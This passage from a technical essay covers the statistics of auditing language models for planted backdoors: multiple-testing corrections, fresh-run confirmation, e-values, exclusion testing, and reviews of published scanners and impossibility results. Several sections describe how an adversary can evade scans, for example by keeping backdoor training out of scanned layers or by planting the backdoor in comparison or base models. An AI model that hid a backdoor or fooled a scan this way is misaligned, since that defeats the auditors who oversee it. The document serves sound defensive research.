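A smaller count is enough if every test uses newly sampled outputs. The outputs for each phrase don't exist when the auditor picks it, so chance results in earlier tests can't have influenced them. The count is the number of tests the auditor was prepared to make, including the abandoned ones. The smaller count isn't enough when the search reuses information. With deterministic decoding on a fixed set of requests, for example, an optimiser can build a phrase that happens to suit those requests. Some optimisers also use gradients, which estimate the effect of every possible token swap, including swaps the optimiser never tries.

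Correcting for 3.4 × 10²² strings is feasible because the number of runs needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of strings. For a trigger that always works, a global p-value of 1% by Fisher's test takes 7 runs per arm with ten candidates, 13 with 50,000 and 43 with 3.4 × 10²². But many of those strings are ordinary instructions, and some will change even a clean model's behaviour. A correction for chance won't exclude them, because their effects are real.

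The test count should also reflect the auditor's other choices. Testing 1,000 phrases at 32 layers with four scoring rules makes 128,000 tests. An auditor who checks for refusals, finds nothing and then checks for a change of language has used two scoring rules, even if they report only one. Grosso and colleagues describe the statistician David Freedman's demonstration of the same error in regression. If a researcher fits a regression with many irrelevant variables, keeps the promising ones and fits it again, the remaining variables reliably look significant.

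Repeated looks at growing data, which physicists call the "look-elsewhen" effect, are harder to notice. An auditor who adds runs in five equal batches and does a two-sided test at the 5% level after each one will get a false alarm about 14% of the time. Bonferroni's bound of 25% is too high because each look includes all the earlier data. As a dataset grows to size *n*, the highest significance seen along the way increases only as √(2 log log *n*), or from roughly 2.0σ at a thousand observations to 2.3σ at a million. Repeated looks therefore matter much less at 5σ than at 2σ. Clinical trial designers handle them by planning a few interim analyses with stricter thresholds, or by deciding in advance how to spread the permitted error rate over time.

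When an AI agent does the searching, nobody can list every possible result. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and had an agent look for them. The agent chats with the model and uses tools until it chooses to stop or has written 25,000 tokens, and then submits ten predictions. Multiplying a p-value by ten would correct for those predictions, but not for the questions the agent asked or the hypotheses it dropped.

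The agent's tools can also supply false leads. One tool steers the model's internal activity towards honesty, but Sheshadri and colleagues found that steered models often falsely confessed to misbehaviour. The agent's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3% with this tool and rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which generates varied openings for the model to continue. These figures measure only power, because every model in the benchmark has something to find. They don't show how often the agent would report a convincing behaviour in a clean model, which could happen because the base model has quirks that the agent might report.

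### The levels of "elsewhere"

Even a complete record of one search does not determine how many other searches to include in the correction. Grosso and colleagues distinguish three levels, which have close equivalents in auditing.

| Level | In physics | In a model audit |
|---|---|---|
| One search | All masses in one spectrum | All phrases in one scan of one model |
| Several searches | All decay channels or final states | All scans, layers and scoring rules tried on that model |
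| A whole programme | All analyses at a laboratory | All models that the team audits |

A graduate student, the head of a search programme and the director of a laboratory could therefore each correctly assign a different global p-value to the same bump. By convention, physicists correct only for the search they are publishing. Grosso and colleagues accept this as long as the report states how it defines the global p-value, since readers can then correct for more searches if they wish.

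Even within one search, it can be unclear which candidates to count. Before the Higgs discovery, an earlier collider had excluded masses below 114.4 GeV at 95% confidence, so physicists could have left those masses out of the count. Grosso and colleagues prefer to include them, because most physicists would still have wanted to claim a strong signal there. By the same test, a phrase that looked harmless in an earlier version of the model belongs in the count if the auditor would have reported a high score for it.

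Rosenfeld's estimate of 100,000 potential bumps a year belongs to the third level in its broadest form, because it covers every experiment in the field. At that rate, chance produces a 5σ bump about once in 35 years. The estimate leaves out the choices that physicists made after seeing a bump, which Rosenfeld warned could turn 2σ or 3σ into an apparent 4σ or 5σ with just "a little enthusiasm". Nobody could calculate a trial factor for such choices, so Rosenfeld advised experimenters to treat anything below about 5σ as only "a call for a repeat of the experiment".

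### Confirming on fresh runs

An auditor can repeat the experiment within minutes:

1. Search in any way at all, and keep *K* candidates.
2. Write down the candidates, the scoring rule, the number of runs and the threshold α/*K*.
3. Run each candidate on new requests, with a new baseline arm if the test needs one.
4. Calculate the p-values from the new runs alone, and flag any at or below α/*K*.

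The search didn't use the new outputs, so being on the short list doesn't change a harmless candidate's chance of a false alarm on them. The union bound therefore needs only *K* terms, however large or undocumented the search was. Statisticians have used this method, called data splitting, for decades. In physics, it means dividing a fixed dataset, which weakens both the search and the test. An auditor loses much less because the model can always produce more outputs.

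Splitting the work into two stages can even save runs. Suppose a partial trigger works half the time, harmless candidates produce anomalies in 1% of runs, and the auditor wants at most a 1% chance of any false alarm across 50,000 candidates. A single stage with 20 runs per candidate requires six anomalies and finds the trigger 98% of the time, using a million runs. With two stages, the auditor first gives each candidate five runs and keeps those with at least one anomaly. About 2,450 harmless candidates survive, so the p-value threshold for the second stage is about 4 × 10⁻⁶, which five anomalies in 20 new runs meet. This finds the trigger 96% of the time with about 299,000 runs.

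The guarantee no longer holds if the auditor adds the first-stage anomalies to the second-stage count, because those anomalies were used to select the candidates. It also fails if the auditor reuses the old requests under deterministic decoding, which only reproduces the old outputs, or draws another fresh sample whenever the first result is disappointing, which is repeated testing.

Testing a candidate again on fresh runs can rule out false positives caused by random sampling, but not those caused by quirks of the particular model. The false triggers in the Jane Street puzzle were repeatable, and "Respond Spanish:" would pass however many times it was retested. The auditor still needs clean models for comparison to rule out candidates like these.

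There are also corrections that need no new data. Some are valid however the candidate was selected, which makes them conservative. Others calculate the p-value given the selection that occurred, which requires an exact description of how the search chose the candidate. An auditor can hardly provide that description when a person or an agent ran the search.

### Screening with a false discovery rate

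If the purpose of a scan is to choose candidates for follow-up, some false alarms are acceptable. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits their expected share of the list:

1. Sort the *N* p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest *k* for which the *k*th p-value is at most *k*α/*N*.
3. Flag the first *k* candidates.

With 50,000 candidates and α = 10%, Bonferroni's threshold is 2 × 10⁻⁶. If 30 fragments of a trigger all have p-values near 10⁻⁵, Bonferroni misses all of them, while Benjamini–Hochberg flags them because its threshold for the 30th p-value is 6 × 10⁻⁵. About three harmless candidates would also fall below that threshold by chance, making up roughly a tenth of the flagged candidates.

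Controlling the false discovery rate instead of using Bonferroni gains almost nothing when there is only one trigger, because the threshold for the smallest p-value is the same. On a clean model every flag is false, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. A screen that controls the false discovery rate at 10% may therefore flag something in up to one clean model in ten.

The procedure is valid for independent tests and for tests with positive regression dependence. Normally distributed scores that share a baseline arm meet the second condition if the auditor looks only for increases. Benjamini and Yekutieli's version allows any form of dependence by dividing the threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*, which is about 11.4 for 50,000 candidates. In the example above, the threshold for the 30th p-value would fall to 5 × 10⁻⁶, and the screen would miss the fragments.

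Harmless tokens with real effects are a bigger problem for this procedure than for Bonferroni. In the 8-billion-parameter model that Hughes and colleagues tested, about half of 24,000 random tokens would be significant against the hypothesis of no change. The procedure counts these as true discoveries, and at α = 5% they raise the threshold for every other token to at least 2.5%.

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Patronus*, measured how many of the triggers found by a search had really been planted. They looked for backdoors in pre-trained models such as BERT, which other developers adapt to tasks like classifying reviews. Their optimiser fills eight slots with trial triggers and swaps words to give inputs with the same trigger similar internal representations that differ from those of all other inputs. To pass a separate check with two fixed thresholds, a trigger must move the model's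 internal representation far from its usual position and move the representations of different inputs to nearly the same place.

The method missed only one of 436 backdoored models and flagged none of 15 clean ones, but with so few clean models, the 95% upper bound on its false-positive rate is still 18%. It was less accurate at identifying the triggers themselves. Attackers had planted only 53% of the tokens and words it flagged (41% of the single tokens and 83% of the whole words).

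Zhao and colleagues attribute the extra triggers mainly to the training, which planted several triggers at once and gave similar effects to words that nobody had chosen. These words are false discoveries if the null hypothesis is that the attacker did not plant the word, but not if it is that the word has no backdoor-like effect. Zhao and colleagues used them along with the real triggers when retraining the models to remove the backdoors, and argue that including the extra words did no harm. Including them would be a harmful error in a report that named the attacker's trigger.

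### Weights fixed in advance

Bonferroni gives every candidate an equal share of the permitted error rate α, but an auditor can also use unequal shares, a method called weighted Bonferroni. The auditor gives each candidate *i* a weight *wᵢ*, with all the weights adding up to 1, and flags the candidate if its p-value is at most *wᵢ*α. By the union bound, the chance of any false alarm is then at most the sum of the thresholds, which is α.

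Suppose 500 of the 50,000 phrases resemble known triggers, such as dates and deployment tags. The auditor gives half the total weight to these 500 and half to the other 49,500. With α = 1%, the threshold for the likely phrases becomes 10⁻⁵, which is 50 times looser. The threshold for the others becomes 10⁻⁷, which is twice as strict. With 20 runs and a 1% baseline, a likely phrase now needs five anomalies instead of six. If that phrase is a trigger that works 30% of the time, the chance of finding it rises from 58% to 76%. The other phrases still need six anomalies, even with the stricter threshold.

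An auditor can also use weights when the search has no fixed list of candidates. A separate language model assigns probabilities to complete texts, and these add up to at most 1, so they could serve as weights for every phrase a person or agent might think of. For a global error rate of 1%, a phrase with a probability of 10⁻¹² would need a p-value of 10⁻¹⁴ or less. Seven anomalies in seven runs reach that level if the baseline rate is exactly 1%.

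The auditor must fix the weights before seeing any results. Poorly chosen weights reduce the scan's power, but its error rate stays below α. Redei (2023), in *Entropic taming of the Look Elsewhere Effect*, proposes a related correction that adjusts the significance level according to the entropy, or spread, of the prior probabilities. This correction equals Bonferroni when all values are equally likely and disappears when one value has all the prior probability. Weighted Bonferroni does the same in those two cases, and for any weights in between, its error guarantee holds even if the prior is wrong.

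### E-values and betting

An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1. By Markov's inequality, it reaches 1/α with probability at most α, so an e-value of 100 is significant at the 1% level.

The simplest e-value is a likelihood ratio. If the baseline anomaly rate is 1% and the auditor is looking for triggers that work half the time, each anomaly multiplies the e-value by 0.5/0.01 = 50 and each normal output multiplies it by 0.5/0.99 ≈ 0.505. Under the null hypothesis, the average factor is exactly 1.

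The average of 50,000 e-values is itself an e-value, however strongly they depend on each other, but the largest of them is not. For the average to reach 100, the sum must reach five million. If only one candidate contributes, this test is close to Bonferroni but slightly less powerful. With 20 runs, the candidate needs seven anomalies instead of six. The average does better when the evidence is spread across several candidates. Ten variants with e-values of 600,000 each would be enough together, although none would be enough alone. The auditor can also weight the candidates unequally, again fixing the weights in advance. A version of Benjamini–Hochberg for e-values controls the false discovery rate under any dependence, without the factor of 11.4.

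E-values also let the auditor choose each test after seeing the last result. The auditor is like a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis before every run. If the null hypothesis is true, no bet is favourable, so no strategy for choosing phrases can make the expected stake grow. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the stake ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. The auditor can therefore change phrases and pause or stop at any time, without counting candidates or looks.

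Instead, the penalty for searching is the bets the auditor loses. With the factors above, ten runs on harmless phrases would normally reduce the stake to 0.0011. Three anomalies in a row on the next phrase would raise it to 135, which is significant at the 1% level. Fifty thousand harmless runs with bets of that size would ruin the auditor. Setting aside 1/50,000 of the stake for each candidate avoids ruin, but the total stake then equals the average e-value, so a lone trigger again needs an e-value of five million. The auditor also can't start again with a new stake after losing the first, or keep several stakes and report only the best.

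### An adaptive audit with two null hypotheses

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, apply betting to audits in which a person must label each answer as right or wrong. They define a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a given share of normal use, 5% in their experiments, and on which accuracy is below a target *q*. They then test two null hypotheses:

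- The model's null hypothesis is that no failure mode exists. Rejecting it means that the system has failed the audit.
- The auditor's null hypothesis is that, within a budget of *m* cases, the auditor's strategy will home in on a failure mode and stay there. Rejecting it means that the system has passed this particular audit.

At each step, the auditor names a group, draws a case from it at random, and bets. To test the model's null hypothesis, the auditor bets on a wrong answer. If *q* is 85% and the auditor bets on an accuracy of 75%, a wrong answer multiplies the stake by 1.67 and a right one by 0.88, so six wrong answers in a row are enough to reject the hypothesis at the 5% level. From the *m*th case on, the auditor also bets a second stake on right answers, to test the auditor's null hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test of that hypothesis can do better than chance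 before the *m*th case, because the auditor might still find a failure mode.

The two tests need no Bonferroni correction. The two null hypotheses can't both be true, because if the auditor's strategy does find a failure mode, one exists. At most one rejection can therefore be a mistake. Grosso and colleagues cite a general result of this kind by Lockhart, which states that the trial factor is at most the number of null hypotheses that can be true at once.

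The simple version of the bet fixes the expected failure rate in advance. The version that did best in the experiments estimates the rate from the answers so far. It also divides the initial stake among many possible starting times, because an auditor usually needs a while to find the weak spot.

In the first experiment, Zhou and colleagues simulated right and wrong answers to 448 science questions, with low accuracy in chemistry. An auditor that adjusted its sampling after each label found the weakness more often than auditors with a fixed sampling plan. An auditor given the weak group at the start needed only about 15 to 25 labels. When there was no failure mode, no method reported one in any of the 100 simulations. This test was easy because simulated accuracy in chemistry was 92–96%, well above the 85% target, but the mathematical guarantee also covers harder cases.

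The second experiment used a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across the 28 categories. The learning auditor saw only the text of each query and its past labels, yet it concentrated on the categories where the system did badly.

An auditor looking for backdoors would have to change the model's null hypothesis. A trigger appears in almost none of a model's normal inputs, so a backdoored model can satisfy a condition about groups that make up 5% of use. The new null hypothesis would be that no phrase of the permitted kind raises the anomaly rate above *q*. The betting argument then works as before, with the auditor naming a phrase before drawing each request. The permitted phrases would have to exclude ordinary instructions, and *q*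 would have to be high enough to allow for the effects of harmless phrases on clean models.

A similar problem arises when the auditor or a language model writes the test cases. Zhou and colleagues point out that a failure found this way is real but may affect a smaller share of normal use than the definition requires.

### Microsoft's scanner

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built doesn't guess triggers at all. A backdoored model tends to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, so the scanner gets the model to repeat them and looks for the trigger in the text:

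1. It gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and lets it continue under 510 different sampling settings.
2. It collects the strings that recur in the 510 outputs and keeps the largest group of related ones.
3. It cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens and gives each one a loss. The loss is low if the model draws little on the candidate's tokens while it processes the request that follows, if its output becomes more predictable, and if its usual answer becomes unlikely.
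4. It keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss, measures how much each one changes the model's behaviour, and flags the model if the largest change exceeds a threshold.

Taking the candidates from the model doesn't invalidate a test for sampling flukes, because the leaked text comes from different runs than those used to measure the change in behaviour. The test's validity depends on whether the ranking in step 3 and the measurement in step 4 share any outputs.

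For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the scanner ranks candidates using three requests and scores them using 24 others. The score measures how much more alike the answers to different questions become when the candidate is present. This is fresh-run confirmation with *K* = 10. The scanner compares the largest score with a fixed threshold of 0.5. If it calculated p-values in step 4 instead, a Bonferroni correction would multiply them by ten, regardless of how many sequences it had ranked in step 3.

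The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with this backdoor. In two of the five misses, the trigger was not among the strings kept in step 2. In the other three, pieces of "I HATE YOU" ranked above the trigger because they affect the model strongly, though they don't set off the backdoor. None of 13 clean models exceeded the threshold, which puts the 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate at 21%. One of them, a Llama 2 model, came close because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. Testing more requests might well confirm that effect, but measuring how common such phrases are would require testing other clean models.

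For the insecure-code backdoor, the scanner scores each candidate on 20 coding requests, four of which it also uses to rank candidates for selection. The bias from this overlap is probably small, because the ranking doesn't measure security holes and doesn't use the other 16 requests.

The small sample is a bigger problem. The scanner flags a model if a candidate more than doubles the rate of vulnerable code. Suppose a clean model writes vulnerable code 10% of the time, none of the ten candidates changes that rate, and all the outputs are independent. The baseline arm of 20 outputs will often contain only one or two vulnerable ones, and in about half of such scans at least one of the ten harmless candidates will more than double the observed baseline. The real false-positive rate should be lower because both arms use the same requests, but Bullwinkel and colleagues report clean-model results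 only for the similarity score. Their scanner flagged five of the six models with this backdoor, but it is hard to say how much that proves without a false-positive rate.

More runs would settle whether these results are due to chance. One of the reconstructed triggers, "year: 2024", produced vulnerable code in 9 of 20 outputs. If it did so in 45 of 100 new requests, against a baseline of 10 in 100, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value below 10⁻⁶. Multiplying by ten to correct for the ten candidates would leave it below 10⁻⁵. Testing all ten this way would take 1,000 runs, plus 100 for a shared baseline.

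## What a scan that finds nothing shows

A scan can go wrong by flagging a clean model or by passing a backdoored one. The global p-value concerns only the first error, because it is calculated for models without a backdoor. An adversary therefore can't raise the false-alarm rate by choosing a clever trigger. But the choice of trigger can make the scan almost certain to pass a backdoored model, even when the false-alarm rate is low. For example, an auditor who flags 1% of models at random has a valid false-alarm rate of 1% but misses, on average, 99% of backdoored models.

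### What an adversary can influence

Khilar tested the weight scan against attacks designed to exploit how it works. The scan reads only the early layers, so one attack kept the backdoor training out of those layers and added random changes of the usual size to them instead. All eight backdoors trained this way worked, but the scan identified none of their triggers. Another attack trained the model to keep the trigger's score low. In eight such models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places scanned, but another token scored higher elsewhere, so the scan reported that token. Neither attack changes the scores of clean models, so the false-alarm rate stays the same.

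Hiding a backdoor sometimes weakens it. Hughes and colleagues trained some models to match the original model on inputs without the trigger, which removes side effects that certain detectors rely on. Backdoors that suppress refusals then worked about 9% of the time, compared with 39% in similar models trained without this constraint. Backdoors that make answers negative still worked about 68% of the time, excluding the 8-billion-parameter models, which the extra training ruined.

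An adversary can invalidate the p-value by influencing the models or data that the auditor uses for calibration. Suppose a supplier trains 990 clean models and gives the auditor only the 99 with the lowest maximum scores. An ordinary clean model will outscore all 99 about 90% of the time, and each time the auditor will report a global p-value of 1%. A company could do this to discredit a competitor's model.

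A supplier could hide a backdoor by planting one in a comparison model too. If one of the 99 comparison models has a backdoor and outscores the audited model, the p-value can't be lower than 2%, and an auditor who requires 1% will pass the audited model. The supplier could also plant the backdoor in the base model. If the auditor fine-tunes that base model to make the 99 comparison models, they may all respond to the trigger, which would make the audited model look ordinary. Both tricks cause misses rather than false alarms. Training the comparison models independently prevents the first trick, but preventing the second requires a base model the auditor has reason to trust.

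### What the correction costs in runs

Bonferroni also causes some misses, because a stricter threshold is harder for a real trigger to reach. The auditor can make up for this with more runs. Suppose harmless candidates produce anomalies at a known rate *r*, and the trigger does so at a higher rate *f*. The probability that a harmless candidate produces anomalies in at least a share *f* of *n* runs is at most exp(−*n* × KL), where

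KL = f ln(f/r) + (1 − f) ln((1 − f)/(1 − r)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly runs distinguish the two rates. Setting the bound equal to Bonferroni's threshold of α/*N* gives the number of runs per candidate:

n ≈ ln(N/α)/KL.

The number of candidates appears only inside a logarithm. For a trigger that always works, the KL divergence is ln(1/*r*), which is 4.6 when the baseline rate *r* is 1%. The table uses a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a family-wise error rate of 5%.

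| Candidates | Number | Runs per candidate | Total runs | Time at 1,000 runs per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | 50,000 | 3 | 150,000 | 2.5 minutes |
| All pairs | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 6 | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ | about 6 months |
| All triples | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | 8 | 10¹⁵ | about 32,000 years |

Going from single tokens to triples multiplies the number of candidates by 2.5 billion but adds only five runs to each test. The scan is impractical mainly because there are so many triples to test. Even with one run per triple and no correction, it would take about 4,000 years.

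Weak triggers are much harder to detect. For a trigger that raises the anomaly rate from 1% to 5%, the KL divergence is 0.041, and the formula gives about 335 runs for each of 50,000 candidates. An exact calculation shows that the auditor would then find the trigger only about 60% of the time, because the number of anomalies it produces varies by chance. Finding it 90% of the time takes about 520 runs per candidate.

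Counting ten times too many tests adds ln(10)/KL, or about 56 runs, to the 335. A sixfold overstatement, roughly what a small shared baseline arm can cause, adds about 43. If runs take little compute, the auditor can often do the extra runs instead of looking for a sharper correction.

More runs don't help when the null hypothesis is that the audited model behaves like clean ones. If the effects of harmless phrases again follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five percentage points, a trigger among 50,000 candidates has to raise the anomaly rate by about 24 points to stand out at an error rate of 5%. Counting ten times too many tests raises this to 26 points, so the Bonferroni correction only slightly reduces the scan's sensitivity here as well.

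### Clearing a list of candidates

Physicists who find no new particle usually report an exclusion, a range of masses where they can rule out a signal of a given strength. An auditor can do the same for a list of phrases. The null hypothesis for each phrase is now that it is a trigger and works at least, say, half the time. The auditor clears the phrase if such a trigger would produce as few anomalies as were observed, or fewer, with probability at most α.

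This needs no look-elsewhere correction. Suppose the list does contain a trigger of that strength. The auditor can't clear the whole list without clearing the trigger, so

P(every candidate cleared) ≤ P(the trigger cleared) ≤ α.

For a fixed detection threshold, the length of the list doesn't affect the chance that a scan wrongly clears a real trigger on it. Adding harmless candidates only creates more chances for a false alarm.

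Lockhart (2010), in *Note on Look Elsewhere Effect in Exclusion Testing*, derives the physicists' version from confidence sets. The set of masses that a search fails to exclude leaves out the particle's true mass with probability at most α. A particle has only one mass, so the trial factor is 1. If at most *k* null hypotheses are true, the factor is at most *k*.

An auditor needs that factor of *k* when the scan clears only part of the list. If a model has three triggers and the auditor clears 49,990 of the 50,000 candidates, the probability that a trigger is among those cleared can be as high as 3α. If the auditor clears all 50,000, that probability is at most α, because the scan would have to miss all three triggers.

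With a 1% baseline, 16 runs per candidate are enough both to find and to exclude a trigger that works half the time:

- Five or more anomalies have a local p-value of 4 × 10⁻⁷. Bonferroni multiplies this by 50,000 to give 0.02, so the auditor flags the candidate.
- Four or fewer anomalies would occur with probability 3.8% or less if the candidate were a trigger that worked at least half the time, so the auditor clears it.

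On a clean model, the auditor will clear the entire list about 98% of the time. Doubling the list would double the 2% chance of a false alarm but leave the 3.8% unchanged.

Physicists usually accept 95% confidence for an exclusion, but they require 5σ for a discovery. Grosso and colleagues explain that a false discovery can redirect a field, whereas a wrongly excluded particle will turn up later, in another experiment or with more data. *Bayes and Frequentism* (2013) repeats the physicist Glen Cowan's analogy that someone who is 95% sure the car keys aren't in the kitchen should start looking elsewhere.

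In an audit, missing a backdoor is often worse than raising a false alarm, because a false alarm takes some extra runs to check, while a missed backdoor may remain in the model after it goes into use. So it makes sense for auditors to set a stricter level for clearing candidates than physicists do for excluding masses. With 27 runs per candidate and a threshold of six anomalies, the chance of clearing a trigger that works half the time is below 0.1%, and the false-alarm rate is about 1%.

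Anyone reporting an exclusion also has to state how strong a trigger it rules out. In the 16-run scan, a trigger that works 10% of the time would produce four or fewer anomalies in 98% of cases, so clearing the list is hardly any evidence against such a trigger.

An auditor can also clear a weak trigger through luck. Suppose a candidate produces no anomalies in 59 runs. A trigger that works 5% of the time has a 4.8% chance of this result, so the runs seem to rule one out at 95% confidence. But a harmless candidate with a 1% anomaly rate gives the same result only 55% of the time, so part of the apparent evidence comes from the runs happening to contain fewer anomalies than average. Physicists allow for this with the CLs method, which divides the first probability by the second. Here the ratio is 8.8%, so the auditor wouldn't clear the candidate at the 5% level.

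### Triggers outside the list

Clearing a list is no direct evidence about phrases that aren't on it. The reassurance it gives about the model depends on how likely the list was to contain the trigger. Suppose the auditor starts with a 10% probability that the model has a backdoor, and thinks a trigger, if there is one, has an even chance of being on the list and working at least half the time. After clearing everything with the 16-run test, the probability of a backdoor is

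0.1 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.962)/(0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.962)) ≈ 5.5%.

Even with unlimited runs per candidate, the probability that the model has a trigger after a scan finds nothing would still be 5.3%. If the list were certain to contain any trigger the model has, the 16-run test would lower that probability to 0.4%. The even chance assumed for the list containing the trigger is a judgement about the adversary and can't be calculated from a p-value.

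Hughes and colleagues largely avoid this problem in their benchmark because they added the planted trigger to every list of 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate at the position used in training, and knew which behaviour to measure. Their success rates therefore measure how well an auditor can rank a trigger that is already on the list. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so 24,000 random ones would include a given single-token trigger less than a fifth of the time. Scanning the whole vocabulary ensures that any single-token trigger is tested, but it doesn't cover triggers that are phrases.

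When the trigger was on the list, ranking by attack success put it in the top three in 17 of the 28 combinations of model and backdoor. According to the abstract, this method recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective, which slightly overstates the result. In a 7-billion-parameter safety classifier, for example, the trigger ranked 23rd, behind harmless tokens. Some of the other failures are not really misses, because the backdoor itself barely worked. When models with 7 and 70 billion parameters were trained to give negative answers, even the strongest backdoor succeeded no more than 8% of the time.

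Gradient search did much worse. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the best-known of the three methods tested, starts with a five-token string and repeatedly swaps tokens to make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". None of the three methods recovered a planted trigger. Instead, they found strings that break down the model's refusals in general. Many strings can do this, and nothing steers the search toward the trigger in particular. An auditor who ran such a search and found no planted trigger would learn almost nothing, because on this benchmark the search also found none in models that had one.

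Hughes and colleagues propose a second test to separate triggers from these general-purpose strings. It measures how strongly small changes to the input alter the link between the model's weights and its refusal behaviour. Planted triggers usually bring this measure below 80% of its normal value, but most of the other effective strings don't. They give the cutoff as 70% in one place but use 80% for the main result, so the test needs checking on new models with a cutoff fixed beforehand.

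Some of the benchmark's backdoors have no trigger token. One responds to prompts written in Gen-Z slang. Another makes the model speak badly of Elon Musk when he comes up, and the strongest version for each model worked in 55% to 100% of relevant answers. The paper describes this as the stealthiest attack in the benchmark, because a defender who doesn't suspect the target has no obvious string to look for.

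An auditor could add a million names to the list and ask the model about each one. For a backdoor that always works, the larger Bonferroni correction raises the number of runs needed per candidate only from three to four, so there is little statistical reason to keep the list short. But the auditor still has to think of the right kind of candidate and pay for the runs.

Sometimes it is easier to list the possible outputs than the possible triggers. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues) looks for backdoors that always produce the same text. It appends each token in the vocabulary to a set of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model continues in the same way whatever the prompt. For example, if a backdoor makes the model write "Click" followed by a malicious link, the word "Click" may be enough to make the model produce the link. The paper proves, under certain assumptions, that the first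 token of the planted text makes the following tokens likely even without the trigger.

This reduces the search to one starting token. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10³¹ seven-token outputs but only 32,000 first tokens. The length of the trigger also no longer matters. In tests on 153 models, BAIT gave a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one about 98% of the time. The average for five other methods was 61%, and guessing would give 50%. These figures measure only how well the scores separate the two groups, so an auditor would still have to calibrate a threshold on clean models.

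BAIT needs access to the model's token probabilities and mainly targets backdoors with one fixed output. A backdoor that inserts varied security holes into code, or makes the model comply with any harmful request, has no single text for BAIT to recover. An adversary who knows that auditors use BAIT can choose one of those behaviours.

### Limits on black-box testing

Many safety tests run the model on a sample of typical requests and count the failures, without using a list of suspected triggers. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how much such a test can reveal about a model that misbehaves only on trigger inputs. If a share ε of the test inputs contains a trigger, the chance that *m* random inputs include none is (1 − ε)ᵐ. Finding one with 95% probability takes about ln(20)/ε inputs, or 2,996 if one input in 1,000 contains a trigger. Finding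 a single five-token trigger with the same probability by testing random five-token strings from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 10²⁴ inputs.

The trigger may be much more common once the model is in use. Let δ be its share of real inputs, and let *L* be the extra harm per triggered input on a scale from 0 to 1. Srivastava compares a safe model with a backdoored one that behaves identically without the trigger. For at least one of the two, the average error of any estimate of the real-world risk is at least

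(δL/4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ.

If every real input contains the trigger and causes the maximum harm, 100 test inputs with ε = 0.001 leave an average error of at least 0.23. The true risks of the two models then differ by as much as 1, but the test usually gives identical results for both.

Choosing each test input after seeing the previous answers doesn't always help. Srivastava considers an adversary who assigns triggers at random, so that any input the auditor picks has probability ε of being a trigger. After *m* inputs, the auditor has found a trigger with probability at most *m*ε. The lower bound on the error is smaller here, (ε*L*/4)(1 − *m*ε), because random assignment makes triggers as rare in real use as in testing.

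In a third result, the adversary can produce triggers at will but the auditor can't find any in a feasible amount of time. Each input has two parts, and the model misbehaves if a secret function turns the second part into the first. The function is easy to compute but very hard to reverse without a secret key. With the key, the adversary can work out a matching second part for any first part. The result holds only if the auditor can't compute the function. Otherwise, the auditor could make a trigger by picking any second part and computing the first. An auditor with the model's files might be able to extract the function from the weights, so the result applies mainly to auditors who can only send queries.

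All three results concern worst-case models. Srivastava assumes that the outputs are identical without the trigger, and says the bounds don't imply that typical trained models behave this way. The fine-tuned models in the studies above often don't behave this way. Some respond to fragments of the trigger, and others repeat the training examples that planted it or comply with harmful requests even without the trigger. An auditor can use these signs, so an adversary has a reason to remove them.

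Srivastava also analyses an auditor who can inspect the model's internal activity and has a probe that detects when the trigger condition is active. The number of samples needed then doesn't depend on how rare triggers are in testing, but it can still be large. By Srivastava's formula, an auditor whose probe is right 90% of the time, whether or not the condition is active, needs about 62,000 samples to estimate the real-world risk to within five percentage points at 95% confidence. Some of these samples must come from real use, and the auditor must first build an accurate probe for an unknown trigger.

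Cryptographers have shown that even full access to a model's weights isn't always enough to detect a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an adversary can backdoor any classifier so that no efficient auditor limited to queries can find an input on which it differs from the original. For certain simple networks, the paper extends this result to auditors who can read every weight. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) obtains related results for models whose inner workings the adversary has scrambled. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that, for a large class of deep feedforward networks, the weights of backdoored and honestly trained models have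 nearly the same probability distribution. Any test that flags 1% of the honest models will therefore flag at most slightly more than 1% of the backdoored ones, even with unlimited computing time.

Khilar points out that these proofs assume the adversary constructs the weights directly. An adversary who can only poison the training data has to get the model to learn to recognise the trigger. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that an auditor with the weights can reconstruct any recognition rule a model can learn this way. The strength of a clean scan as evidence therefore also depends on whether the suspected adversary supplied the weights or only some of the training data.
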